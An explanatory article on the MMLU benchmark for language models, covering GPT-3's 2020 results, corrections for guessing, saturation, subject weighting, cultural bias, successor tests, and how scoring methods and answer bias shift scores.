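# Measuring which subjects a language model answers well: the MMLU test and its results for GPT-3

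## The 57-subject test and GPT-3

MMLU is a multiple-choice test for language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Its questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, September 2020) introduced the test to show where a model is strong and where it is weak. The main model tested was GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced earlier that year. GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy varied widely by subject, from 69% in US Foreign Policy to 26% in College Chemistry.

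### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks, single letters. For the input "The capital of France is", the model outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers add up to 1, and in a good model most of the total falls on "Paris". To produce a longer text, software picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The same numbers also give the probability of a whole passage, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply:

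P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A multiple-choice exam question fits this scheme with little adjustment. If the input ends with "Answer:", the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D can be taken as the model's answer.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text and have the model output probabilities for the next token at each position. They then adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody marks the important facts in the text, but a model can predict a sentence about the kidney more easily if its parameters encode something about kidneys, so it acquires factual knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict. By 2020, the training text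 of such models included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites.

GPT-3 was the largest model of its type at the time. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), it had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 570 gigabytes of text. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters.

Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a language model to perform a particular task mostly relied on fine-tuning, which meant training the pretrained model further on examples of the task, often thousands of them, and so changing its parameters. GPT-3 made it practical to skip this training and put everything the model needs for the task into the prompt, the text it receives as input. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the question. A few-shot prompt adds some worked examples with their answers, and MMLU uses five. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's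 parameters, so the examples have no effect on the next prompt unless the user includes them again.

This difference is important in a test of knowledge. A model fine-tuned on thousands of exam questions may score well because it has learned the habits of question writers, such as how they phrase wrong options. Five examples can convey the format of a test but very little of its content. A zero-shot or few-shot score therefore mostly reflects what the model learned in pretraining, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure. They also thought this approach was closer to the way people learn. Nobody learns the whole of the law from practice questions. Fewer than 5,000 questions from the American multistate bar exam were available, while one legal encyclopedia alone runs to 164 volumes.

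Fine-tuned models were still strong competitors to GPT-3. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had fine-tuned on other sets of questions, scored 48.9% on MMLU without training on MMLU itself, five percentage points above GPT-3.

### Why the earlier tests had run out

MMLU was a response to a problem that had come up twice in two years: language models caught up with human scores soon after a new test came out. In 2018 researchers introduced GLUE, a set of nine tasks on understanding English sentences, with one overall score. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best model's score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019. To see how much room for improvement was left, Nangia and Bowman gave the tasks to crowd workers, who learned each one from brief instructions and 20 examples. The workers averaged 87.1, and by early July the best model had reached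 88.4.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) had anticipated this in *SuperGLUE*, the successor to GLUE. They kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added six more that were difficult for the models of the day. Most college-educated English speakers should be able to solve every task, so they ruled out anything that called for specialised knowledge, such as medical notes and scientific papers. In a typical item, the model must say whether a brand of root beer is a Pepsi product, using a short passage on the brand's history that contains everything needed for the answer, including the fact that the Coca-Cola Company bottles it.

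Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that models were performing at essentially the human level on SuperGLUE roughly a year after its release. Models had taken about as long to reach that level on GLUE. Recent models had also come close to human scores on several tests of common sense within about a year, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a described situation.

These victories were limited, because "human level" on GLUE meant the level of crowd workers with a few minutes of preparation, and the tasks covered a narrow range. Hendrycks and colleagues took the near-human scores as a sign that the tests were missing something, since the same models were far below people in their overall grasp of language. They thought the tests were missing specialised knowledge. Pretraining exposed models to textbooks, encyclopedias and professional websites, but the popular tests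 measured either linguistic skill or things almost every child can do. Nobody had measured how much specialised knowledge the models had acquired across many fields. MMLU in effect reversed SuperGLUE's rule on content by asking about things people have to study.

### One question, and what a score means

One of the College Biology questions concerns a population in which 1 person in 400 has a certain cancer. A completely recessive allele causes it, meaning that only people with two copies of this gene variant fall ill. The question asks what share of the population carries the allele without being expected to develop the disease, on the assumption that the population is in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, a textbook condition under which the two copies combine at random. The options are:

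- (A) 1/400
- (B) 19/400
- (C) 20/400
- (D) 38/400

If the allele makes up a share q of all copies of the gene, then a share q² of people have two copies. So q² = 1/400 and q = 1/20. Healthy carriers have one copy of the allele and one normal copy, which can happen in two ways, so their share is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400, which is answer D. Each wrong option matches a specific mistake. A is the share of people who are ill, B leaves out the factor of two, and C is the frequency of the allele. To get the answer by reasoning, a model needs to know some genetics and do three steps of arithmetic. Many other MMLU questions need only a fact, such as the trimester in which morning sickness usually occurs.

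Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It should be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing, or 25% with four options. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% of MMLU right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get 89.8%. They used the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the real exams where they could find them (about 87% for the US medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess where they could not. The expert figure is a rough target, since it doesn't come from a group of people taking the whole test.

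Because a quarter of blind guesses succeed, raw accuracy overstates knowledge. There is an old correction for this. Suppose a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

and solving for k gives

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

For GPT-3, a = 0.439, so k = 0.189 / 0.75, or about 0.25. On 100 questions, a test-taker who knew 25 of the answers and guessed on the other 75 would be expected to get about 19 of the guesses right, for a total of about 44, which matches GPT-3's score. The correction also widens the gaps between subjects. GPT-3's 69% in US Foreign Policy corresponds to knowing 59% of the answers, and its 26% in College Chemistry to knowing about 1%.

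The formula generalises to m options as k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m), which is useful for comparing tests. On a yes/no test, an accuracy of 60% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers. GPT-3's raw score on MMLU was 16 points lower than that 60%, but it corresponds to knowing a larger share of the answers.

The correction is based on the crude assumption that every answer is either fully known or a complete blank. Real test-takers can often rule out an option or two. A model that could never identify the right answer but could always narrow the options to two or three would score between 33% and 50%, and GPT-3's 43.9% falls in that range. By contrast, a model that has learned a common misconception will score below chance on questions that depend on it. GPT-3 also does not guess at random when it lacks an answer, because the evaluators took whichever letter had the highest probability. The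 value k is best treated as a rescaled score, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfection.

### Where the test stands in late 2026

MMLU stayed useful for longer than its predecessors. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that GLUE was useful for about two years and MMLU for roughly four. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and o1 scored 91.8% in late 2024, passing the estimated score for experts.

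The most convenient scores for current models come from *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*, for which Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the test themselves, once per model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4%, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max 93.8%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 92.6%, Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-Flash 92.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 90.7% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 87.5%. The table compares the main figures, with the correction for guessing applied to each.

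| Test-taker | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | Source of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 0% | by definition |
| Crowd workers, 2020 | 34.5% | 13% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| GPT-3, few-shot, 2020 | 43.9% | 25% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 86.4% | 82% | *From BERT to Frontier Agents* |
| Experts, estimate of 2020 | 89.8% | 86% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
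| o1, 2024 | 91.8% | 89% | *From BERT to Frontier Agents* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2026 | 94.4% | 93% | Li and colleagues |

The usual word for this condition is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models score close to the highest level observed and statistics cannot reliably tell them apart. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study showed saturation. The method compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that noise could produce. For a score s on n questions, it estimates the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, as √(s(1 − s)/√n). For the five best of the six current models listed above, from Gemini 3.8 Flash at 94.4% to GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.7%, the margin is about 6.7 points at the 95% level. The actual gap is 3.7 points, so by this standard MMLU no longer separates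 the five.

That verdict depends heavily on the √n in the formula. The textbook version divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues used √n to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their comparison. For MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, dividing by n shrinks the margin to about 0.6 points, and the first and fifth models are then clearly different. Sampling noise is therefore a weak reason to distrust small gaps on MMLU, and the wording of the prompt is a better one. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, changes to the prompt used to shift MMLU scores by 4 to 5 points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place.

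Models with nearly the same MMLU score can also score very differently on harder questions. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists a developer-reported MMLU score of 90.6% for Sarvam-105B, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI. Li and colleagues measured almost the same score for GPT-5.6 Sol. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Sarvam-105B scores 78.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.1%. Developers reported no MMLU score for any of the four leading models that Agarwal and Jain surveyed in August 2026.

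Many evaluators have moved to MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024 with ten options per question, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 10%. At first, it again showed clear differences between models. Two OpenAI models one point apart on MMLU were nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. But Stanford HAI found that by early 2026 scores on the new test were also bunching together, with the top 15 models within just over 4 points of each other.

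Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026) argue in *EduArt* that high average scores on general tests reveal little about a model's results in single subjects. Their test has 871 questions on art history alone. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the successors to MMLU, has 2,500 questions across hundreds of topics, which they estimate is about 25 per topic. MMLU, by contrast, has at least 100 test questions in each of its 57 subjects.

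## Choosing the subjects and collecting the questions

A subject score depends on which subjects the test's builders include, where they get the questions and how many they give each subject. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a broad range of subjects that people have to study, and they needed questions that were free to collect. The supply of free questions shaped MMLU about as much as the wish for breadth did.

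### Subjects, groups and levels

MMLU's 57 subjects fall into four groups. STEM has 19 subjects, the humanities 13 and the social sciences 12. The remaining 13 are grouped as "other" because they fit nowhere else or had too few freely available questions. They include Professional Medicine, Virology, Marketing and Global Facts. The grouping is loose, with Anatomy under STEM but Medical Genetics under "other", so anyone who wants a model's medical score has to combine subjects from both groups.

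Hendrycks and colleagues included Security Studies, which covers topics such as terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, to see how far a model's knowledge extends into obscure fields. They included law and morality because future systems will need to understand what is legal and what is ethical. A typical Moral Scenarios question describes driving very fast on a racetrack and driving very fast in the suburbs, and asks which of these actions are clearly wrong.

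Twenty-five subjects have a level in their names: one elementary, 14 high school, six college and four professional. Mathematics appears at three levels and psychology at two. The levels let an evaluator distinguish a model that does poorly throughout a field from one that does well only on the basics. People usually learn the levels in order, and hardly anyone passes college mathematics without mastering arithmetic. But a language model's training text mixes all the levels, so each level needs its own questions.

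However, the levels have no common scale. High School Psychology has questions like those on Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students can take for college credit. Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for a licensing exam. If a model does worse on the professional subject, the cause may be harder material or the differences in topics and question style.

### Free practice questions

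Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. They used practice material for the US medical licensing exam, the bar exam and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for American graduate schools. They also took questions from undergraduate courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books.

Exam questions suit this purpose because examiners write them to separate people who have studied from those who haven't, and because a program can mark multiple-choice answers without judgement. In 2020 there was no standard way to mark freely written text. Hendrycks and colleagues used only text questions because models like GPT-3 could not process images.

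Some subjects test skills that their names don't suggest. According to the *MMLU* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation tool, a prompt with five worked examples averages 1,257 characters in Abstract Algebra and 13,421 in High School European History. The history prompts are so long because the questions include historical documents. One question reprints the English Act of Supremacy of 1534 and asks what Parliament wished to argue. A careful reader can make some progress using only the passage, so the history scores partly measure reading comprehension, which the earlier tests already covered.

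Later test builders learned to distrust free practice material. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test of graduate-level knowledge, at first let annotators rely on exercise websites. The answers there were often wrong, even where the sites described them as verified, and correcting them took a great deal of time and money. Several leading models, including GPT-4o, also tended to give the same wrong answers as the websites, with the same faulty working, which suggests the models had seen the sites in training. MMLU drew on similar material, so it could also contain wrong answers and questions that models have seen in training.

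The students collected 15,908 questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues divided into three sets. Five questions per subject are the worked examples in few-shot prompts. Another 1,540 form a validation set for trying out settings. The rest are test questions, which developers should use only for the final score. If developers also used them to choose between prompt wordings, the score would rise without any gain in the model's knowledge. In Abstract Algebra, for example, TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test* page lists 5 example questions, 11 validation questions and 100 test questions.

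Hendrycks and colleagues report 14,079 test questions, but the version in circulation has 14,042 by EvalScope's count. The missing 37 could change a model's accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point at most. The ten smallest subjects have 100 test questions each, more than most exams for people have. Each question is therefore worth one percentage point in these subjects, and chance moves the scores by several points.

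### Two human yardsticks

The crowd workers who scored 34.5% came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Crowd workers had averaged 87.1 on GLUE, so the low score supports the claim that MMLU tests knowledge people have to study to acquire. It is weaker support for the claim that GPT-3, at 43.9%, knew more than an ordinary person, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how many workers took the test, how long they had or whether they could look things up, and people paid by the task have a reason to hurry.

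The expert accuracy of 89.8% is an estimate based on 95th-percentile exam scores and guesses. No one person would reach the 95th percentile in all 57 subjects, which include the medical licensing and bar exams, so the estimate describes a panel with a top candidate for each subject. A single model that matched it would have broader knowledge than any person.

The guesses also make small differences from the 89.8% estimate meaningless. OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% in 2024, 2.0 points above the estimate. If half of the questions belong to subjects with a guessed figure, and the guesses are 4 points too low, the true expert score would also be 91.8%. The estimate is precise enough to show that models have reached the range of well-prepared specialists on this kind of question, but not to show when they passed them.

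*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, requires developers with a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They must also describe the testing conditions and any differences from the model's test. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and describe another reference point. MMLU's crowd-worker figure lacks most of these details, and its expert figure would count under the standard only as a substitute for a baseline.

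Benchmark reports still commonly omit human baselines or details about them. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 benchmark reports for models that process both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit.

### Averages over questions and averages over subjects

MMLU's subjects differ greatly in size. The median subject has 173 test questions, but Professional Law has 1,534 and Moral Scenarios has 895. These two are 3.5% of the subjects but have 17.3% of the test questions. The table shows the total for each of the four groups, based on EvalScope's counts.

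| Group | Subjects | Share of subjects | Test questions | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 13 | 22.8% | 4,705 | 33.5% |
| Social sciences | 12 | 21.1% | 3,077 | 21.9% |
| STEM | 19 | 33.3% | 3,153 | 22.5% |
| Other | 13 | 22.8% | 3,107 | 22.1% |

There are therefore two ways to average. If subject i has nᵢ questions and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, then

average over questions = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + n₅₇a₅₇) / 14,042

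average over subjects = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₅₇) / 57

The average over questions and the average over subjects are equal only when accuracy is uncorrelated with subject size. Suppose a model improves by 20 points each on Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, and on no other subject. The average over questions rises by 3.5 points and the average over subjects by 0.7. If the model instead improves by 20 points on each of the ten smallest subjects, the average over questions rises by 1.4 points and the average over subjects by 3.5.

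Hendrycks and colleagues published weighted averages. Weighting GPT-3's four group scores by number of questions gives 43.8%, close to the published 43.9%, while weighting them by number of subjects gives 43.3%. The choice of weights has little effect on GPT-3's overall score, but it can have a large effect within a group. Professional Law and Moral Scenarios make up 52% of the humanities questions, and GPT-3 did especially badly on both. It scored 40.8% in the humanities and 50.4% in the social sciences. If it had scored 30% on the two large subjects, it would have needed about 52% on the other humanities questions to reach 40.8%. A model can therefore have a low humanities score and still do well in history and philosophy.

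The average over questions gives the share of this collection that a model gets right, and the collection partly reflects how much practice material was free in 2020. The average over subjects treats all 57 as equally important, although the list has three subjects called mathematics and only one called sociology. Neither average is the correct one, and an evaluator with a specific use in mind can choose weights to match it, for instance by counting only the medical subjects. According to Epoch AI's *MMLU* page, model reports frequently use the overall score as a headline figure for general knowledge.

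### The mixture decides what the score measures

Two tests of "general ability" can have quite different mixes of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which a language model has labelled every question by subject, skill and cultural focus. The subject labels were 87% accurate on a validation set. By these labels, over half of MMLU is humanities and social science, which agrees with the 55.4% in MMLU's own grouping. The share is only 25.5% in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes on their answers.

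The differences are larger between languages. KMMLU, the Korean counterpart of MMLU, is 76.1% STEM. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of STEM questions and 80% of all others in both English and Korean. It would score 75.5% on MMLU, which is 22.5% STEM, and 64.8% on KMMLU. Someone who compared the two totals would conclude that the model is almost 11 points worse in Korean. Comparing the languages subject by subject would avoid this mistake.

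### American content and translated tests

MMLU's sources were in English and many were American, which affects more than obvious cases such as High School US History. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues had 200 annotators examine 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in total. At least three people judged whether answering each question correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect, and the majority decided. By this measure, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Of the questions that depend on a region, 64.5% concern North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those that depend on a culture, 86.5% concern Western culture, followed by South Asian culture at 4%.

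The slant is uneven across subjects. About 2% of the sampled STEM questions were culturally sensitive, compared with 35% in the social sciences and 68% in the humanities. In Moral Scenarios, every sampled question was culturally sensitive, partly because test-takers are instructed to apply US moral standards. Singh and colleagues sampled the same number of questions from each subject, so their overall figure of 28% gives every subject equal weight. Weighting the results for the four subject groups by the number of questions each has in the test gives roughly 35%.

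This content is appropriate for an English-language test based on American exams, where a subject called US Foreign Policy should be about the United States. It becomes a problem when developers translate the questions and use them to measure ability in Hindi or Swahili. OpenAI hired professional translators to produce a version in 14 languages. Singh and colleagues produced one in 42, using machine translation with human edits where available. Better translation removes language errors, but a bar exam question translated into Swahili still tests knowledge of American law.

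Singh and colleagues also tested whether the culturally sensitive questions affect comparisons between models. They ranked 14 models on the sensitive questions and on the neutral ones, and compared each ranking with the one for the whole sample. They counted an average of 5.7 rank changes per language on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones, and concluded that the sensitive questions distort rankings. Some of this difference would appear even if cultural content had no effect, because neutral questions make up 72% of the whole sample and so their ranking tends to resemble the overall one. The sensitive set is also smaller, which makes its ranking noisier.

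Models answered the culturally sensitive questions more accurately than the others on the full sample, but less accurately on a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language. Most of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models are generally stronger.

Instead of translating an existing test, researchers can build a new one from local exams. For *GreekMMLU*, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) collected 21,805 questions in 45 subjects from Greek school, university, professional and government exams. They argue that a translated test doesn't separate understanding Greek from carrying over knowledge learned in English. Law, history and civics also depend on the country. The subjects in *GreekMMLU* include Greek Mythology, Driving Rules and Maritime Safety. The team keeps 4,948 questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

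Results from local exams are hard to compare with MMLU's. GreekMMLU has two to four options per question, so its chance level is above 25%, and it counts medicine and agriculture as STEM. Local tests replace the American content that a translated test keeps, but they also change MMLU's mixture of subjects, as the Korean case shows. A developer needs both kinds of test to measure how good a model's Greek is and how much it knows about Greece.

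### How later tests chose their subjects

Most successors to MMLU are meant to be harder, but they differ in breadth. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, slightly fewer than MMLU. The SuperGPQA team objected that both tests concentrate on common fields such as mathematics, physics and law and neglect areas like agriculture and light industry. Their test covers 285 disciplines, with at least 50 questions in each. People who had a doctorate or were working towards one chose the sources, preferably worked examples from textbooks. Students at leading Chinese universities then turned the material into multiple-choice questions.

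SuperGPQA covers many disciplines, but its questions are spread unevenly among them. Science, engineering and medicine account for 77.2% of the questions, so the overall score mostly measures technical knowledge. Sociology has only 143 questions. The team started with a similar number of reference books for each discipline, and attributes the imbalance to the process of collecting and checking questions.

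To get around the shortage of questions, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Encyclo-K*, extracted about 21,500 true statements from 62 textbooks and had a language model write a false version of nearly every one. A program then combines eight to ten statements into a question about which of them are correct, and it can make new combinations for each test. This method lets test builders choose how many questions to give each discipline. Liang and colleagues made the numbers proportional to the statements they had collected for each discipline, which gave science 1,242 questions and philosophy 61.

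*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has no fixed list of subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed original questions and named the subject of each, which produced over a hundred subjects, including classical ballet and marine biology. A $500,000 prize pool rewarded the best questions.

Most subjects have well under 25 questions because so much of the exam is mathematics. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 976 mathematics questions among the 2,158 that need no image, which leaves 1,182 for all other subjects. Even the broad categories are small. In engineering, the published text-only accuracies of eight models are all multiples of about 1.6 points, which implies 62 questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the eight, with 14.5%, or nine correct answers.

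| Test | Questions | Subjects | Average per subject | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 57 | 246 | 4 options |
| GreekMMLU | 21,805 | 45 | 485 | 2 to 4 options |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 285 | 93 | 9.67 options on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | over 100 | under 25 | mostly short answers |

Phan and colleagues also selected questions that were hard for models. An expert could submit a short-answer question only if a set of leading models all got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one of them got it right. The chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam are therefore a sample of what the models of 2024 could not do, so a low score on them reveals little about how much chemistry a model knows. MMLU's chemistry questions are closer to a sample of what chemistry students face in exams. Phan and colleagues also excluded questions about what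 is ethical, so their exam has no counterpart to Moral Scenarios.

In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% of them correctly. The selection is large enough to rank models overall, but if it still covers a hundred subjects, it has only about ten questions for each, far too few to measure how well a model answers each subject.

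## Asking the questions and scoring the answers

A model's score on a subject depends on how the evaluator asks the questions and how a program marks the output, even when the questions stay the same. In one comparison, the same model scored 64% on MMLU with one evaluation program and 49% with another.

### One question as GPT-3 received it

A question in US Foreign Policy, GPT-3's best subject, asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. In shortened form, the options are:

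- (A) It damaged support for the American economic model
- (B) It caused anger at the US for exaggerating the crisis
- (C) It raised support for American leadership under President Obama
- (D) It reduced the use of the dollar worldwide

The correct answer is A.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 each question as part of one continuous text. For US foreign policy, the text begins, "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy." Five solved questions from the same subject follow, each with four options, the word "Answer:" and the correct letter. The new question and its options come next, and the text ends with "Answer:". The five examples make a letter the natural continuation, although the prompt contains no instruction to reply with one. Every question in a subject uses the same five examples.

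The evaluators then took the most probable of the four letters as GPT-3's answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models handle such questions, writes the rule as

ŷ = argmax [P(A | x), P(B | x), P(C | x), P(D | x)]

where x is the whole prompt and argmax picks out the letter with the highest probability. The rule always produces an answer. If a model gives A a probability of 2% and each of the other letters 1%, its answer is A, even though it would almost certainly have written something else.

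### Three ways to score the same output

Letter scoring is one of three common methods, which can give different results for the same output. The table below shows invented probabilities for the question about the financial crisis. The third column is the probability of the option's text given its letter.

| Option | Letter | Text after the letter | Letter and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.110 |
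| B | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.084 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.126 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.048 |

The most probable first token is none of the letters but the word "It", at 0.25.

Letter scoring picks the letter with the highest number in the second column, which here is A, the right answer. The model gets the mark whenever it ranks the right letter above the other three, even if it would not have written a letter at all.

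Full-answer scoring, in the version that includes the letter, compares the values in the last column and selects C, which is wrong. C's text is easier to predict, partly because "Obama" is almost certain after "President". This method favors the option with the most probable wording, and that probability depends on phrasing and length as well as truth. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so longer options tend to score lower. To compensate, evaluators can take the logarithm of the product and divide it by the number of tokens. If the full answer has 15 tokens for A and 12 for C, the results are −0.147 and −0.173, so A now has the higher score.

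In generated-answer scoring, the model writes out its answer. In this example, the model would start with "It", and a program that checks for a letter would mark the answer wrong even if the sentence went on to state option A. The score therefore depends on following the format as well as knowing the answer. Of the three methods, this one is closest to what a user sees.

A more lenient program can look for the option that best matches the model's text. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for UnifiedQA, the fine-tuned model that beat GPT-3 by five points, and counted whichever option shared the most tokens with its output as its answer. The five-point gap therefore reflects differences in both scoring and the models themselves.

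In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, investigated. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* presents its findings and compares three programs that run the test. The original MMLU program used letter scoring. HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford, scored the letter the model generated, and a program from the research group EleutherAI used full-answer scoring.

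| Model | Letter | Generated answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The first two methods give very similar scores, because after seeing five examples these models almost always answer with a letter. With full-answer scoring, LLaMA-65B loses almost 15 points, GPT-NeoX-20B gains 7, and Falcon-40B moves from third place to first. The EleutherAI program also left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", so the scoring method may not account for the whole difference. EleutherAI's volunteers later changed their program to match the original.

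The choice of method could raise a model's score in one subject and lower it in another, because the wording and length of the answer options may affect the scores. Options in mathematics are often a single number, while options in law can be long sentences.

### Linking an answer to its letter

Under letter scoring, a model has to find the right answer and then link it to its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* gives the example of a question about the colour of corn, where the model must find the answer "yellow" and then link it to option A.

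*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) showed how much scores depend on the second step, linking the answer to its letter. Until then, evaluators had usually given a model the question without the options and compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length. Robinson and colleagues instead listed the options in the prompt and asked for a letter. Across 20 sets of questions, a model that was good at linking did much better with this method than with the older one. Models that are bad at linking don't get this benefit, because they can identify the right answer and still output the wrong letter.

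Shuffling the options is a simple way to check for this skill. If a model chooses "pizza" when it is option A, it should choose C when "pizza" moves to C. A model that stays with A is responding to the letter or its position. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) describes this check and reports that Robinson and colleagues found even GPT-3 weak at linking options to their letters.

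GPT-3's 43.9% may therefore understate what it knew. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers, links a known answer to its letter with probability b, and otherwise guesses. The correction for guessing then gives k × b instead of k. GPT-3's corrected score is about 0.25, so if b were 0.8, the model would have known just over 31% of the answers. If b is the same for every subject, the ranking of subjects doesn't change, but b may well be lower when the options are long sentences than when they are single numbers.

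The ability to link answers to letters is also a likely explanation for the Hugging Face results. GPT-NeoX-20B was barely above chance by letter, so its letter probabilities contained almost no information about the right answer. Full-answer scoring also counts the probabilities of the answer's words, and a true statement tends to be somewhat more probable than a false one. LLaMA-65B could already link answers to letters, so the words mostly added noise. Among the LLaMA models, the loss from full-answer scoring grows from 0.9 points for the smallest to 14.8 for the largest. Falcon-40B fits this explanation less well. It scored higher than LLaMA-13B by letter but lost only 3.1 points, compared with 9.3 for LLaMA-13B, so something besides linking must be involved.

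The weak models' gain also may not come entirely from knowledge. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that it is often possible to answer items from popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question, so the options themselves contain clues. A method that compares the wording of options could pick up some of these clues.

### Bias towards certain answers

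GPT-3 also favoured some answers for reasons unrelated to the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that GPT-3's few-shot answers were biased towards answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and tokens common in the pretraining text. In one experiment, GPT-3 classified texts as positive or negative. Three quarters of the worked examples were positive, but the last one was negative, and GPT-3 classified nearly 90% of the texts as negative.

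An MMLU prompt cannot entirely avoid the first of these biases. It has five examples and four letters, so at least one letter must occur more than once. The favoured letter can also differ between subjects, because each subject has its own examples. A model that always answers D still gets about a quarter of the questions right if the correct answers are spread evenly. Bias lowers scores most where the model has partial knowledge, because a strong preference for D outweighs a slight preference for the right answer. Bias can also raise a score by luck. If D is the correct answer to 32 of a subject's 100 questions, a model that always answers D scores 32%.

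*Calibrate Before Use* also proposes a correction. The evaluator replaces the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and records the probability of each answer. Any preference the model shows here is bias, which the evaluator removes by dividing the probabilities for the real question by these. Suppose a model gives D a probability of 0.36 and A 0.30 on a real question, but 0.40 and 0.20 on "N/A". Dividing gives 0.9 for D and 1.5 for A, so the corrected answer is A. Hendrycks and colleagues, who had published MMLU five months earlier, used the raw probabilities. Researchers later found a similar problem in other models. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), work from that year traced models' preference for certain options to a preference for particular tokens.

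Prompt details matter much less for current models on tests like this. The research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (the temperature sets how randomly the model picks tokens). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance because the test has only 198 questions.

### Standardised runs and developers' own scores

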